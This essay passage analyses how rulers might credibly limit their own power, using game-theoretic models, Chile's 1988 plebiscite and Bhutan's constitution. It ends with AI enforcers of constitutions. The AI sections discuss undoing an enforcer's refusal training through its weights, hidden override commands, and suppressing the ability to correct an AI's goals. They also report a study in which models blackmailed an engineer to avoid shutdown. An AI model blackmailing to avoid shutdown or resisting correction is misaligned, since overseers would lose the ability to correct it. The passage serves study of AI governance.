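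A strong court, by contrast, can remove the leader itself, so he keeps his promises as long as v(n|m) is not negative. With equal forces, this allows up to R/[2c(δ + λ)] captains, which is 36 in Myerson's example and 180 if outside challengers never come. The ruler's promises stay credible because his captains are now his rivals. This brings back the enforcement dilemma, because a ruler whose captains can depose him does not hold all the power.

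Myerson openly assumes that every regime eventually faces a challenge from outside and then needs people to fight for it willingly. He acknowledges that rulers such as Ivan the Terrible and Stalin abused their own courtiers, and explains that a tyrant can spread so much suspicion that nobody dares to organise against him. He treats such tyrannies as exceptions, in which the early supporters failed to foresee how their leader would behave. His assumption would not hold for a permanent world ruler, who would have no outside challengers.

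The model still applies to how such a ruler might come to power. Before the last battle, a leader who needs help has good reason to offer his supporters a strong court, and they have good reason to insist on one. Once he has won, he has good reason to dissolve it, so supporters who think ahead would want a court that could still remove him when he no longer needed them. A leader who could win without supporters would not have to offer them anything.

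### Whose promises a court protects

Unlike the promise to pay Myerson's captains, the promise to the newspapers is meant to protect everyone from the ruler's mistakes. Myerson argues that a ruler's court can enforce such promises too, if its members would react to a broken constitution as they would if the ruler cheated one of them. They are most likely to react this way if the ruler has proclaimed respect for the constitution from the start, because breaking it would then shock the people who trust him.

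It is less likely to help people whom the courtiers regard as outsiders. The leader can cheat them without losing anyone's support, and if an editor has exposed the courtiers' own corruption, they might welcome the closure of her paper. The court may also be small. Myerson considers an oligarchy in which all the captains share the revenue equally. Because each new captain would take a full share, the members prefer to keep others out, and in his example they settle on 18 captains where a single leader would have recruited 30.

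Even a large court restrains the ruler only if its members have some power of their own. The political scientist Anne Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain an autocrat only when they give other members of the elite real access to the state. She defines institutions as rules and procedures that distribute power within the ruling group, such as rules of succession or the appointment of other leaders to key posts. They reduce the ruler's personal authority by strengthening the people around her. In Meng's model, an autocrat decides how far to limit herself before two rounds of bargaining with the elite.

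A ruler who creates a council to protect the press can ignore it if its members only meet twice a year. If they also run the treasury and the police, they can refuse to pay for a raid on a newspaper or to send the officers, even after she has changed her mind. Chile's service chiefs had similar means of resistance. Dragu and Polborn (2013) point out that rulers have always depended on administrators to carry out their policies, and that this dependence can also lead a government to respect legal limits. A ruler who could do without administrators would not face this restraint.

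Editors can use Meng's finding to judge a promise before anyone has tested it. They can ask who would have to cooperate if the ruler broke it, and whether those people could safely refuse. The finding also implies that a ruler must give up a lot to make a credible promise, and a ruler with no rivals has little reason to do so.

The AI developer Anthropic is a small present-day example of leaders giving part of their power to an independent body. The company filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public and has since listed them, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Anthropic After the IPO*. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove most of the board. The company intends the trustees to be independent and to have no financial interest in it. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic’s dual-class share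 structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Trust's power over the board has no expiry date. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

The trust is less secure than its lack of an expiry date suggests, because others can change its powers. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. In June 2026, before the public filing, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement.

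The power to choose most of a board is real access in Meng's sense, since a board can normally replace a company's managers. The power to amend the arrangement lets stockholders correct a trust that has gone wrong, but it would also let them remove one that was doing its job. Anthropic's case doesn't show how a ruler without rivals would behave. If its managers ignored the trust's directors, the directors could go to court, and the state would enforce the judgment. Anthropic also has competitors, and it could lose customers and investors.

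### Reasons that do not depend on rivals

A ruler whom nobody can challenge might still keep its word out of conscience, because it thinks breaking a promise is wrong. It might also act from moral conviction, believing that people have a right to a free press, or that it is probably mistaken about something important and ought to hear its critics. A ruler moved only by conviction will close the newspapers if it comes to believe they do more harm than good, while one moved by conscience may leave them open because it promised to.

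The leader in Myerson's model cares only about income, but conscience is easy to add. Suppose that no challenger will ever come, and that breaking his word would distress the leader as much as losing 100 units of income. If he cheats his captains, he keeps their yearly pay for ever, which at a discount rate of 0.05 is worth twenty times the yearly amount. He will therefore keep his promise if their pay totals no more than 5 units a year, out of a revenue of 90. Conscience gives him a reason to keep his word even without rivals, but a large enough gain would outweigh it unless he refused to break a promise however much he stood to gain.

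Other people cannot see the ruler's conscience, so they have to judge the ruler by what it did before it became supreme. A reputation earned then might make its later promises believable, but the ruler still had rivals at the time, and an ambitious hypocrite would have behaved just as well as an honest leader. Suppose that editors think their ruler is equally likely to be honest or a hypocrite, and that nine in ten leaders of either kind keep their promises while rivals are watching. After seeing a spotless record, the editors should still think the chances even.

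The editors would learn more from occasions when the ruler could have cheated without harm to itself. For example, it might have paid a debt to a creditor who had lost all the papers, or left a hostile newspaper alone when nobody would have missed it. Suppose the ruler is equally likely to be honest or a hypocrite, and that nine in ten honest leaders keep their promises on such occasions but only three in ten hypocrites do. A ruler who kept one is then honest with a probability of 75%. A clever hypocrite will also make such gestures while they require little sacrifice. The editors can allow for this by giving more weight to promises that required a large one, but no promise the ruler kept on its way to power will have been as tempting to break as those it makes once it rules the world.

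## Chile and Bhutan, where absolute rulers limited themselves

General Augusto Pinochet had led Chile's military government for fifteen years when he lost a vote on whether he should stay for eight more. He gave up the presidency in March 1990. Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the fourth king of Bhutan, ordered a constitution that lets parliament and the voters remove a king, and he abdicated before it took effect. Both men already ruled their countries when they accepted these limits, so neither was making promises to win power. If Hobbes was right that nobody can bind himself, something else must have made them keep their promises.

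### Four commanders who needed rules

On 11 September 1973 the heads of Chile's army, navy, air force and national police overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende. They formed a council, or junta, and took over the powers to govern, make laws and change the constitution. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile* records that the junta's first decree made Pinochet president of the junta.

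The four men met in secret, so for years outsiders had to guess how they reached decisions. For *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, Barros used word-for-word transcripts of their meetings. A librarian at Chile's Library of Congress kept telling him that she knew nothing of any such minutes, but a retired officer who owned a full set lent it to him. Every few days for three months, they met at a car park in Santiago to exchange volumes from the boot of the officer's car. Barros had begun with the usual view that Pinochet ruled alone, but he gradually gave it up as he read the junta's records.

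Chile's armed services had always been separate, so an admiral did not take orders from a general. The four members of the junta were therefore equals, and they needed rules almost at once to govern together. In 1974 and 1975 they dropped the idea of rotating the presidency and gave it to Pinochet. The junta kept the power to make laws, and all its members had to agree to each one.

To make laws alone, Pinochet first had to change the rule that required the others' consent, and changing it also required their consent. Each of them had a reason to refuse, since agreeing would end his own say in making laws, and each commanded his own forces.

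Hobbes could reply that he had always allowed for a sovereign assembly, which can repeal its own rules just as a king can. But under a unanimity rule, it can do so only when all its members agree. If they disagree, the old rule stands, and a member who wants to break it has to defy colleagues who have ships and aircraft. The rule therefore bound each of the four commanders individually, but not all of them acting together.

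While the junta's members agreed, nothing in Chilean law restrained them. Barros shows that the Supreme Court did not interfere with the military tribunals and that the writ of *amparo*, a remedy similar to habeas corpus, did not protect people whom the security forces seized. Hilbink (2007), in *Judges Beyond Politics in Democracy and Dictatorship*, found that judges trained under democratic governments strongly supported the regime. Chile's truth commission later counted close to 3,000 people murdered, of whom nearly 1,000 had disappeared.

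### The constitution of 1980

In the late 1970s Pinochet tried to take over the junta's lawmaking power. Leigh, the air force commander, was his most outspoken opponent, and in July 1978 the other three members dismissed him. But according to Barros, the navy and air force commanders successfully defended the sharing of power within the junta, and the constitution of 1980 was the compromise that ended the dispute. Because it left the junta's organisation unchanged, many outsiders thought it merely prolonged Pinochet's rule.

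The document's permanent articles described a future civilian government with a strong president and a partly appointed Senate. The transitional articles kept Pinochet as president, and the junta as the legislature, for most of the 1980s. Near the end of that period the commanders would name one candidate for president, and voters would accept or reject him. If they rejected him, Chile would hold competitive elections about a year later.

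The generals controlled the whole country and had little obvious need to limit their own power. Montes and Vial (2005), in *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile*, give four reasons why they did. The officers wanted their economic changes and their ban on Marxism to outlast them. They also thought that force and economic growth would not make their rule legitimate indefinitely. Chile had a long legal tradition, and its courts and businesses worked badly without clear law. Finally, foreign governments had been pressing the regime over human rights, especially after its secret police killed the former foreign minister Orlando Letelier with a car bomb in Washington.

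Pinochet first proposed a presidential term of sixteen years, and accepted eight. The junta put the constitution to a vote on 11 September 1980, a month after announcing the vote. It had banned political parties and censored the press. There was no register of voters, and the regime appointed everyone who ran the polls and counted the ballots. The official result was 67% in favour.

The constitution's permanent articles mostly restricted the civilian politicians who would come later. This fits Elster's revised view that people who write constitutions generally mean to bind others. But the constitution also created a court with authority over the junta's own laws, and the court began to use that authority.

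### The court and the plebiscite

The Constitutional Tribunal had seven members. According to Country Studies' *The Constitutional Tribunal*, the Supreme Court chose three and the National Security Council, on which the military had a majority, chose two. The president and the Senate chose one each, but there was no Senate in the 1980s, so no elected body helped choose the members. The Tribunal had to review all laws on elections and political parties before they took effect.

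In 1985 the Constitutional Tribunal examined the junta's bill for an electoral tribunal, the body that would count votes and hear complaints. Under the bill, the electoral tribunal would start work at the first congressional elections, so no independent body would supervise the earlier vote on the junta's candidate. One of the constitution's transitional articles set the same starting date, so the literal wording supported the junta.

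The judges ruled against it anyway. Fernández González (2022) describes their reasoning in *Seis sentencias relevantes del Tribunal Constitucional de Chile sobre derechos políticos*. They read the transitional article together with a permanent one that required a public electoral system, and held that a vote without an electoral tribunal could hardly be legitimate. They added that the people would exercise sovereignty in this plebiscite, which would open the way to the full constitution.

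In another ruling, on 5 April 1988, the judges pressed the junta to fill gaps in its voting law. The law had no rules to give both sides equal access to the press, radio and television, and it did not do enough for independents who wanted campaign offices and observers at the polls. The opposition had hardly appeared on television since the coup, but in the campaign that September each side had fifteen minutes of free television time every night.

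These rulings are stronger evidence of self-binding than the unanimity rule is, because every member of the junta had already approved the bills, and the junta still gave way to seven judges without an army. Barros's account suggests that to defy the Tribunal openly, the commanders would have had to agree on doing so and on what would replace the constitution, which was also the agreement that kept peace among them. Any commander who preferred the existing arrangement could refuse.

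By the end of June 1988 about six and a half million Chileans had registered, according to *Marco jurídico-político del plebiscito de 1988*. The commanders chose Pinochet as their candidate, under an exception that allowed him to stand again, which *El plebiscito presidencial de 1988* describes. The vote took place on 5 October. The electoral tribunal, which without the 1985 ruling would not yet have existed, checked the returns from 22,278 polling tables. The Tribunal Calificador de Elecciones' *Sentencia Plebiscito 1988* (1988) gives the result:

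| | Votes | Share of all votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| No | 3,967,579 | 54.71% |
| Yes | 3,119,110 | 43.01% |
| Spoiled | 94,594 | 1.31% |
| Blank | 70,660 | 0.97% |

Leaving out spoiled and blank ballots, Pinochet lost by 56% to 44%. Nearly 98% of registered voters took part.

That night the government was slow to release figures. Fernando Matthei, who had succeeded Leigh as head of the air force, told reporters on his way into the presidential palace that the No had won. Matthei later said that Pinochet asked the commanders for emergency powers at the meeting that followed, and that he himself refused. The next evening Pinochet appeared on television in uniform after a month in civilian clothes. Barros recounts in *Military Dictatorship and Constitutionalism in Chile* (2002) that Pinochet told the country it had voted only on a person, and that the constitution and its timetable stood. Under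 that timetable, he had another seventeen months in office.

### Other explanations for Pinochet's departure

Barros concludes that a dictatorship can limit itself when a group holds power, because no single member can then change the rules as he likes. Many scholars of Chile had instead seen one-man rule. The political scientist Genaro Arriagada described how Pinochet used promotions and retirements to remove possible rivals from the army. On this view, the other commanders approved whatever Pinochet decided, the constitution was meant to keep him in power until 1997, and he held the plebiscite because he expected to win. Leigh's dismissal is good evidence for this view.

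That may well be why he allowed the vote. It explains less well why he accepted the result, since a ruler whose junta approved whatever he asked could have obtained his emergency powers that night. The two readings are also less opposed than they seem, because Pinochet could dominate the army and the daily work of government and still lack the power to cancel an election against the wishes of the navy and the air force. The minutes are excellent evidence of how the junta made laws in ordinary times, but weaker evidence of what the commanders would have done if Pinochet had sent troops into the streets.

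Foreign pressure is another possible explanation. In the days before the vote, American diplomats heard that the government might cancel it and warned against doing so. Foreign observers had come to watch, and the Catholic Church had spent years defending the regime's victims. Pressure from abroad cannot fully explain the outcome, because it was already strong in the 1970s and the regime survived it. It may have worked by giving the commanders reasons to refuse Pinochet. A world ruler's colleagues would have no such reasons, because there would be no foreign governments to pressure them.

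Montes and Vial put more weight on Chile's political parties and its habit of following the law. The opposition used the few rights that the constitution allowed, and each step made the next one harder to stop. Once millions of people had registered and the parties had trained their own observers, cancelling the vote would have provoked far more people than refusing to schedule it. This account is consistent with Barros's, but it depends on citizens who had lived in a democracy until 1973 and remembered how to run one.

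### What the junta left behind

Chileans were still bound by Pinochet's constitution after his defeat. In its original form, it gave 26 Senate seats to elected members and nine to appointees, four of whom had to be former commanders of the armed forces and police. If all nine appointees opposed an elected government, it would have needed 18 of the 26 elected senators (69%) for a bare majority. Four of the seven members of the National Security Council were serving commanders, and the president could not freely dismiss them.

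The parties negotiated changes in 1989, including more elected senators, but Pinochet remained head of the army until March 1998. Congress did not abolish the appointed seats or let the president dismiss commanders until 2005.

After mass protests in 2019, 78% of voters supported writing a new constitution. An elected convention dominated by the left and independents drafted one, but about 62% of voters rejected it in September 2022, in a compulsory vote with nearly 86% turnout. A council with a right-wing majority then drafted another, which about 56% rejected in December 2023. The 1980 constitution therefore stayed in force, with its many amendments.

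Chileans rejected two particular replacements for the junta's constitution, which survived because it was the default. Its survival does not show that they came to approve of it. Still, they were able to reject it, amend it and vote on proposed successors, which nobody could have done in 1975.

### A king who distrusted kingship

Bhutan, a small Buddhist kingdom between India and China, has had hereditary kings since 1907. In 1968 the third king gave up his veto over the National Assembly and let its members hold a vote of confidence in him every three years.

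These limits did not outlast him. His son became the fourth king in 1972, at seventeen, and soon took back the veto and abolished the confidence vote. Gallenkamp (2011), in *The History of Institutional Change in the Kingdom of Bhutan*, writes that nobody objected, and thinks the new king was taking a precaution, since conspirators had murdered the prime minister in 1964 and someone had tried to kill the previous king a year later. Hobbes would have expected this, since nobody could stop the new king from removing limits he found inconvenient.

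In 1998 the same son handed executive power to ministers elected by the Assembly and restored the confidence vote he had abolished. In September 2001 he ordered the drafting of a constitution. Kinga reports in *The Constitution* that the king thought monarchy had an inherent weakness because it depends on one person, and even a king with good intentions may change. The king also said the country should make the move while it was peaceful and prosperous, before a crisis forced it to.

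Many of his subjects disagreed. He sent every household a copy of the draft, and he and the crown prince held public meetings in every district, where the main complaint was that parliamentary democracy had come too early. The king had planned a referendum, but it never took place because officials feared that people would reject the constitution. Officials later treated the public meetings as a kind of referendum. The king therefore limited his own power without asking for the consent that would have made the limits democratic.

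In December 2005 he announced that he would abdicate in 2008, but he stepped down a year later, at 51. His son signed the constitution on 18 July 2008.

### What Article 2 requires

The rules for the monarchy are in Article 2 of the text that the Constitute Project publishes as *Bhutan's Constitution of 2008*. A king must step down at 65, provided that his heir has come of age. Parliament can also remove him, though only for wilful violations of the constitution or permanent mental disability. The procedure has three stages:

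1. At least two-thirds of all members of parliament must submit the motion.
2. At least three-quarters of all members must pass it in a joint sitting, after the king has had a chance to answer.
3. A simple majority of the votes cast in a national referendum must approve it.

Parliament has 72 members, so 48 must submit the motion and 54 must pass it, which means 19 can block it. The king appoints five members of the upper house, and if those five stayed loyal, he would need only 14 elected members to support him to keep his throne. If he lost the referendum, the crown would pass to his heir.

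Parliament cannot change any of this without another referendum, so a majority loyal to the king cannot quietly repeal the retirement age. The requirement also protects the crown, because an elected parliament cannot reduce the king's powers in Article 2 without persuading a public that reveres him. Those powers include granting pardons and citizenship, and acting on matters that the law does not cover.

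Nobody has tested these rules on a king. The present one was born in 1980, so he will not reach 65 until 2045.

### What held the Bhutanese reform in place

Gallenkamp, who admires the monarchy, credits the fourth king's foresight and finds no crisis or public demand that could have compelled him. There were also prudent reasons to give up power. In the neighbouring kingdom of Sikkim, Nepali immigrants came to outnumber the earlier inhabitants, unrest followed, and India absorbed the country in 1975. India also had a treaty right to guide Bhutan's foreign policy until 2007. A king who remembered Sikkim might think his dynasty would last longer if it gave up power early. India supported the change and helped organise the elections, though this does not show that it had asked for them.

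The king may have started the reform out of prudence and conviction, but neither could prevent him from stopping it. Most people would have been relieved if he had kept his powers, so they were unlikely to defend the reform against him. He tied his reputation to the reform by announcing it publicly. Once he abdicated, the decision was no longer his. His son postponed his own coronation until the constitution was in place, so he was crowned under its rules.

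Under the new order, voters have since corrected ordinary political mistakes. In 2008 one party won 45 of the 47 seats in the National Assembly, and voters removed it five years later. They also voted out the governing parties of the day in 2018 and in the election that ended in January 2024. Only people whom Bhutan counted as citizens had this power.

### The people the new order left out

The Lhotshampa are Nepali-speaking people of southern Bhutan, most of them Hindus. A 1958 law gave many of them citizenship. After the fall of Sikkim, the fourth king's government tightened the citizenship rules in 1977 and 1985, and it tried to make the south adopt northern customs. In 1988 its census takers classed many residents as illegal immigrants. Protests and violence followed. *Countries at the Crossroads 2011* (2011) reports that about 90,000 Lhotshampa fled or were forced out in the early 1990s,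 while Gallenkamp puts the figure nearer 100,000. Scholars still dispute how many were directly forced to leave and how far the government organised the abuses.

The constitution did not fix this. A census in 2005 listed 82,000 Nepali-speaking residents as non-nationals, and they could not vote in 2008, when the electorate numbered 318,465. The constitution grants citizenship by birth only to people with two citizen parents, so children in many of these families could also be excluded. It also forbids parties based on region, language or religion. The election commission rejected a party that claimed to speak for the downtrodden, saying its membership was not diverse enough.

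Elections bring out the grievances of people who can vote in them. Bhutan had already removed many of the people with the most reason to complain about the expulsions, so politicians competing for votes after 2008 had little to gain by raising the issue. The expulsions therefore kept elections from correcting the mistake.

Other countries provided most of the remedy. From 2007 the United States and seven other countries resettled more than 110,000 refugees from the camps in Nepal, and several thousand stayed behind. In 2025 the United States began deporting some of the resettled refugees to Bhutan, mostly after criminal convictions. Deportees said that Bhutanese officials drove them to the Indian border soon after they landed. Some made their way back to the camps in Nepal, where police arrested several for entering illegally. Seventeen years after the constitution, Bhutan still had no general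 way for the refugees to return. The king kept the power to grant citizenship, so he could admit some of them without waiting for parliament.

### Who could have reversed the limits

In Chile, no single commander could legally undo the bargain. Together they could have overturned it by force, but only if they all agreed. Because the ruler had never ruled alone, the limit held even though he wanted to stay in power. Bhutan is closer to the case of a lone supreme ruler. Until he abdicated, the king could have cancelled the reform at any time, as he had cancelled his father's, so the limit depended on his own will.

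Both sets of limits protected people inside the system better than its victims. Chile's unanimity rule protected commanders from one another while their men were killing prisoners. Bhutan's constitution protects citizens, but the government had decided who counted as a citizen before adopting it. Myerson's court has the same weakness, because it may ignore how a ruler treats outsiders. The two countries differ in how much they can still correct, since Bhutan could readmit the living refugees but Chile cannot reverse the killings.

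### The trouble with learning from successes

Historians study Chile and Bhutan because the limits held. The two cases can show how a limit works, but they are little help in estimating how often limits succeed. That estimate would require a list of all the autocrats who promised to restrain themselves, including those who soon broke promises that few people now remember. The list would include failures such as Bhutan's own limits of the 1960s and China's presidential term limits. Barros concedes in *Dictatorship and the Rule of Law* (2003) that rule-bound dictatorships may not be common.

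Luck also affects which cases look like successes. The plebiscite really tested the limits on Pinochet's power only because he lost. If about 424,000 Chileans, or 6% of those who cast valid votes, had switched from No to Yes, he would have won another eight years, and most people would probably have remembered the same junta, court and constitution as a façade.

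## Artificial intelligence as the enforcer of a ruler's promise

Pinochet left office partly because the other commanders could refuse to help him stay. A ruler who governed through machines would not need anyone's help, but could build a machine to refuse in the commanders' place. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, and later MacAskill, have described how a dominant power could train an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to uphold a set of rules and give it the means to enforce them. Under such an AGI-enforced constitution, the ruler's promise would be upheld by a system that the ruler could not dismiss and that had no ambitions of its own.

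### How to build the enforcer

MacAskill's Forethought paper *Persistent Path-Dependence* condenses the longer argument of *AGI and Lock-in* into four steps. It starts with a hegemon (perhaps a country, company, alliance or world government) whose military power nobody can match.

The hegemon first writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand it and to have the goal of enforcing it. The constitution can be far more detailed than a written text. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a new technology, because writing recorded too little of their views. An AGI could spend years discussing borderline cases with the founders, and could keep enough data about the founders to predict what they would have said about other cases. If it becomes possible to emulate a human brain on a computer, the founders could also store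 copies of their own minds.

Next, the hegemon gives the system the power to enforce the constitution. The AGI might run the country itself, or the hegemon could design every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear or disputed. The robots would also watch for anyone trying to build forces that do not obey the constitution.

The third step is to store copies of the AGI's neural weights (the numbers that determine how a trained system behaves) in many places. If there are five copies and each has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that most of them are corrupt is about one in 100,000. But copying protects only against accidents, because somebody with authority over all five sites could overwrite every copy.

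Finally, the hegemon reloads the original AGI from time to time to check that the working enforcers still uphold the constitution. The enforcers have to learn about a changing world, and their goals might shift as they do. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

### Promises between rivals and promises by a winner

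Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest, speculatively, that AI systems with chosen goals could solve commitment problems. Groups that disagree about values could agree on a compromise, design AI systems to pursue it, and give those systems the military means to enforce it. MacAskill extends the idea to treaties. Two countries could agree that all their military and police AI systems would uphold a treaty, provided each could verify the other's systems by examining their weights.

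In these bargains, each party can inspect the enforcer before handing over any power. The supporters in Myerson's model could demand such an enforcer before the leader's last battle, and the enforcer might still make him keep his promise after he had dissolved their court. A ruler that has already won faces no such demand, so it would need its own reasons to want the enforcer.

It would also have to convince people that the enforcer was genuine. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies the similar problem of how the United States, if it gained a great lead in AI, could persuade other countries that it would not use that lead to threaten their survival. One option, which the paper calls a foreclosure guarantee, is an action that makes later aggression very difficult or impossible, such as building only AI systems that refuse to help with it.

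Other countries would then have to believe that the American systems they knew about would refuse, and that no secret systems would comply. Checking for secret systems might mean tracking much of the computing hardware in the United States. A world ruler's subjects would have the same two doubts, and no foreign intelligence service to investigate for them. The enforcer could inspect the data centres itself, but its report would reassure only people who already trusted it.

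### Fixing an outcome, or fixing how people may change it

*AGI and Lock-in* lists revering a particular religion and making future decisions democratically among the goals that an AGI could preserve. A hegemon would follow the same four steps for either, but the religious goal would fix an outcome, while the democratic one would fix only the conditions under which people can change their minds.

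In the second use, which the paper describes, an institution stays stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change. A group that was very unsure what the future should look like might secure good conditions for later deliberation, and let nothing alter those conditions except the results of the deliberation. The paper notes that a dominant institution could probably prevent revolutions and still let the population change the system by voting. The enforcer would stop a general who marched on parliament, and would remove a president who refused to leave office after losing an election. An informed observer could then predict that elections would continue for a very long time, but not who would win them.

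An enforcer would have to verify the paper's two examples of endorsed change, voting and moral reflection, in very different ways. Anyone can count the ballots from a vote, but reflection leaves no such record, so the enforcer would have to judge whether people had changed their minds because of a good argument or because of propaganda. To protect reflection from manipulation, it would need a theory of which kinds of persuasion are legitimate, and the ruler would have supplied that theory. An enforcer that only counted votes would need much less judgement, but it would accept the votes of a population that the ruler had deceived.

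### A guarantee of elections every five years

Suppose a world ruler orders an enforcer to guarantee a government election every five years, and gives it command of the police and the army for that purpose. Four years later, polls suggest that the ruler's party will lose badly.

The ruler might try to retrain the enforcer. Developers often train AI systems to refuse certain requests, but Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to the weights can cheaply undo this training. If the ruler's engineers keep the weights, they can remove the guarantee before polling day. They can also replace the stored original with one that approves the change when consulted. The enforcer would therefore have to guard its own weights, along with the data centres and power stations that keep it running.

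The enforcer would also have to control the development of new AI, or the ruler could commission a successor that doesn't protect elections. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system helps build the next only if the next carries the same guarantee, but they expect this to be extremely hard to achieve. Research in other fields leaves another gap, because an enforcer that would never help cancel an election might still help develop a drug that makes voters docile.

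An enforcer that closed all these gaps would control most of what had made the ruler supreme. The enforcement dilemma would remain, because power would have moved from the ruler to the machine. The machine's advantage over a human guard is that, if its builders succeeded, it would use that power only to uphold the rule. Whether it became an oppressor, as Hobbes warned a protector can, would depend on how well they had trained it.

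A cleverer ruler would leave the enforcer alone and dispute what counts as an election. Whether the enforcer would accept a vote like the Chilean junta's in 1980, which had no electoral register, depends on what its makers taught it. Unlike a judge, the stored original cannot be bribed or frightened. But the ruler commissioned it, and a ruler who wanted a loophole could have had it taught from the start that an election needs only one candidate.

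Honest drafters also leave gaps. AI companies publish specifications for how their models should behave. Anthropic reports that researchers tested such specifications with more than 300,000 queries that forced models from four companies to choose between values. They found thousands of cases in which a specification contradicted itself or could be read in more than one way. A constitution for the world would also face cases its founders never imagined. If people learn to copy their minds, a rich candidate might make a million copies of himself the week before the vote. The AI enforcing the constitution could only guess whether the founders would have let the copies vote, and its guess would decide who governs.

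Somebody also has to be able to amend the rule. If the ruler can do it alone, the guarantee doesn't bind the ruler. If an elected parliament can, one majority could abolish the next election. Requiring a referendum of all voters is safer, though they might also vote to abolish elections. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public take part in repeatedly revising an AI system's constitution, and offers starting points for a first version in Denmark. Under a world ruler, the enforcer would need a definition of the public before the first revision. Bhutan's government decided who counted as a citizen before it consulted citizens, and a world ruler could likewise decide who counts as the public before consulting it.

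Lastly, the specification might be wrong. The drafters might, for example, give a vote to every adult resident on Earth. If most people live elsewhere three centuries later, a minority on one planet will choose the government for everybody, and the enforcer will block every attempt to include the others. Human officials often soften a bad law by ignoring it, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on people protesting it. These refusals are a crude form of error correction, and an army of perfectly obedient robots would end them.

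The drafters could reduce this danger by training the enforcer to serve the purpose of the rule instead of its wording. *AGI and Lock-in* expects that an AGI could have a strong understanding of the purpose of the institution it serves. Such an enforcer might extend the vote to Mars without waiting for an amendment. It might also decide that holding an election a year late, or barring a candidate it considered a danger to democracy, would better serve the rule's purpose. The more freedom it has to correct the drafters' mistakes, the more the future depends on its judgement.

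### The ruler's override

A ruler who foresaw these problems might keep a secret command that suspends the enforcer. The ruler could then give the settlers on Mars their votes, but could also cancel an election it was about to lose.

An enforcer with an override still restrains everyone who does not know the override command, including ministers, generals and perhaps the ruler's heirs. Patell and Guest describe a parallel in the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, which stop an individual from firing one without authorisation but do not stop the military as a whole. The override would likewise leave the ruler as free as Hobbes said every sovereign is.

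If there is no override, a drafting mistake lasts as long as the enforcer does. So does a mistake in training, which may be harder to detect. Even if the constitution is excellent, the enforcer might have learned something slightly different. Patell and Guest note that researchers often regard the ability to change an AI system's goals as necessary for preventing accidents with powerful AI. A guarantee that had to last through many generations of AI systems would probably require its builders to deliberately suppress that ability. Patell and Guest add that the same technique could lock in malicious principles.

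An override that works only for genuine corrections requires someone to judge which corrections are genuine. A ruler who wants to cancel an election will call the cancellation a correction, claiming that the electoral roll is full of errors or that an epidemic makes voting dangerous, and sometimes the claim will be true. The promise no longer binds a ruler who can judge such claims itself, but if the enforcer judges them, nobody can correct the enforcer.

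### Delays and divided keys

The ruler could accept a slow override as a compromise between a full override and none. For example, the enforcer could wait six years after the ruler publishes an amendment before carrying it out, and apply the same delay to any change in the delay. The ruler could repeal an ordinary waiting period at once, but this enforcer would refuse to carry out the repeal early. Since elections take place every five years, at least one would fall within every waiting period, and the constitution could let the new parliament strike out the pending amendment. The ruler could then no longer cancel the election it expected to lose.

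The drawback is that every real mistake would also last at least six years. That is tolerable for an error in the electoral roll, but it would be disastrous if the enforcer had misread its instructions and was breaking up quarantines during an epidemic because they kept people from the polls.

Another possibility is to divide the override among several people. Suppose that there are five keyholders, and that each would approve a harmful amendment with a probability of 20% and a needed correction with a probability of 80%. If they decide independently, the results depend on how many of them must agree:

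| Keys needed, out of five | Chance that a harmful amendment passes | Chance that a needed correction passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 33% |

Requiring three keys out of five does better on both counts than a single ruler with the same judgement, who would pass 20% of harmful amendments and 80% of needed corrections. Requiring all five keys stops nearly all harmful amendments but also blocks two out of three needed corrections. These figures assume the keyholders think for themselves. If the ruler appoints all five, or can threaten their families, five keys are hardly better than one. The enforcer could protect the keyholders and ensure new ones come from outside the ruler's circle. The keyholders would then share power with the ruler, but only over amendments.

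Patell and Guest also consider escrow, in which an independent party holds something valuable and keeps it if the owner breaks the promise. For example, the United States might house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States attacked another country, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest warn that a country strong enough to attack might also be strong enough to take the chips back. A world ruler would face a more basic problem, because there would be no foreign country to hold the chips.

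The ruler might instead keep the override for a trial period and build the enforcer to ignore it afterwards. *AGI and Lock-in* observes that an institution does not need to be perfectly stable from the beginning, because its founders could make it secure for a few decades and extend that period as they became surer of what they wanted. A trial lasting four elections would expose many drafting errors, though not one that only matters once most people have left Earth. It would also give the ruler twenty years to make sure that the override never lapsed. MacAskill describes how leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to make themselves secure for twenty more, and then for forty, which Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity".

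### What experiments on current AI systems suggest

All of these designs assume that engineers can give an AI system a lasting commitment to a rule. Research from 2026 shows some progress towards this and some reasons for doubt.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the conduct of Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system resisted very similar temptations. Its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the system reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

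A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well in the test and better in a broader audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should behave, also helped, and the benefit lasted through later rounds of training. This suggests that an enforcer's makers should teach it why elections matter, not just train it on thousands of imaginary coups. But Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations and do not rule out harmful behaviour in others, and an enforcer would first face its most important cases when it already commanded an army.

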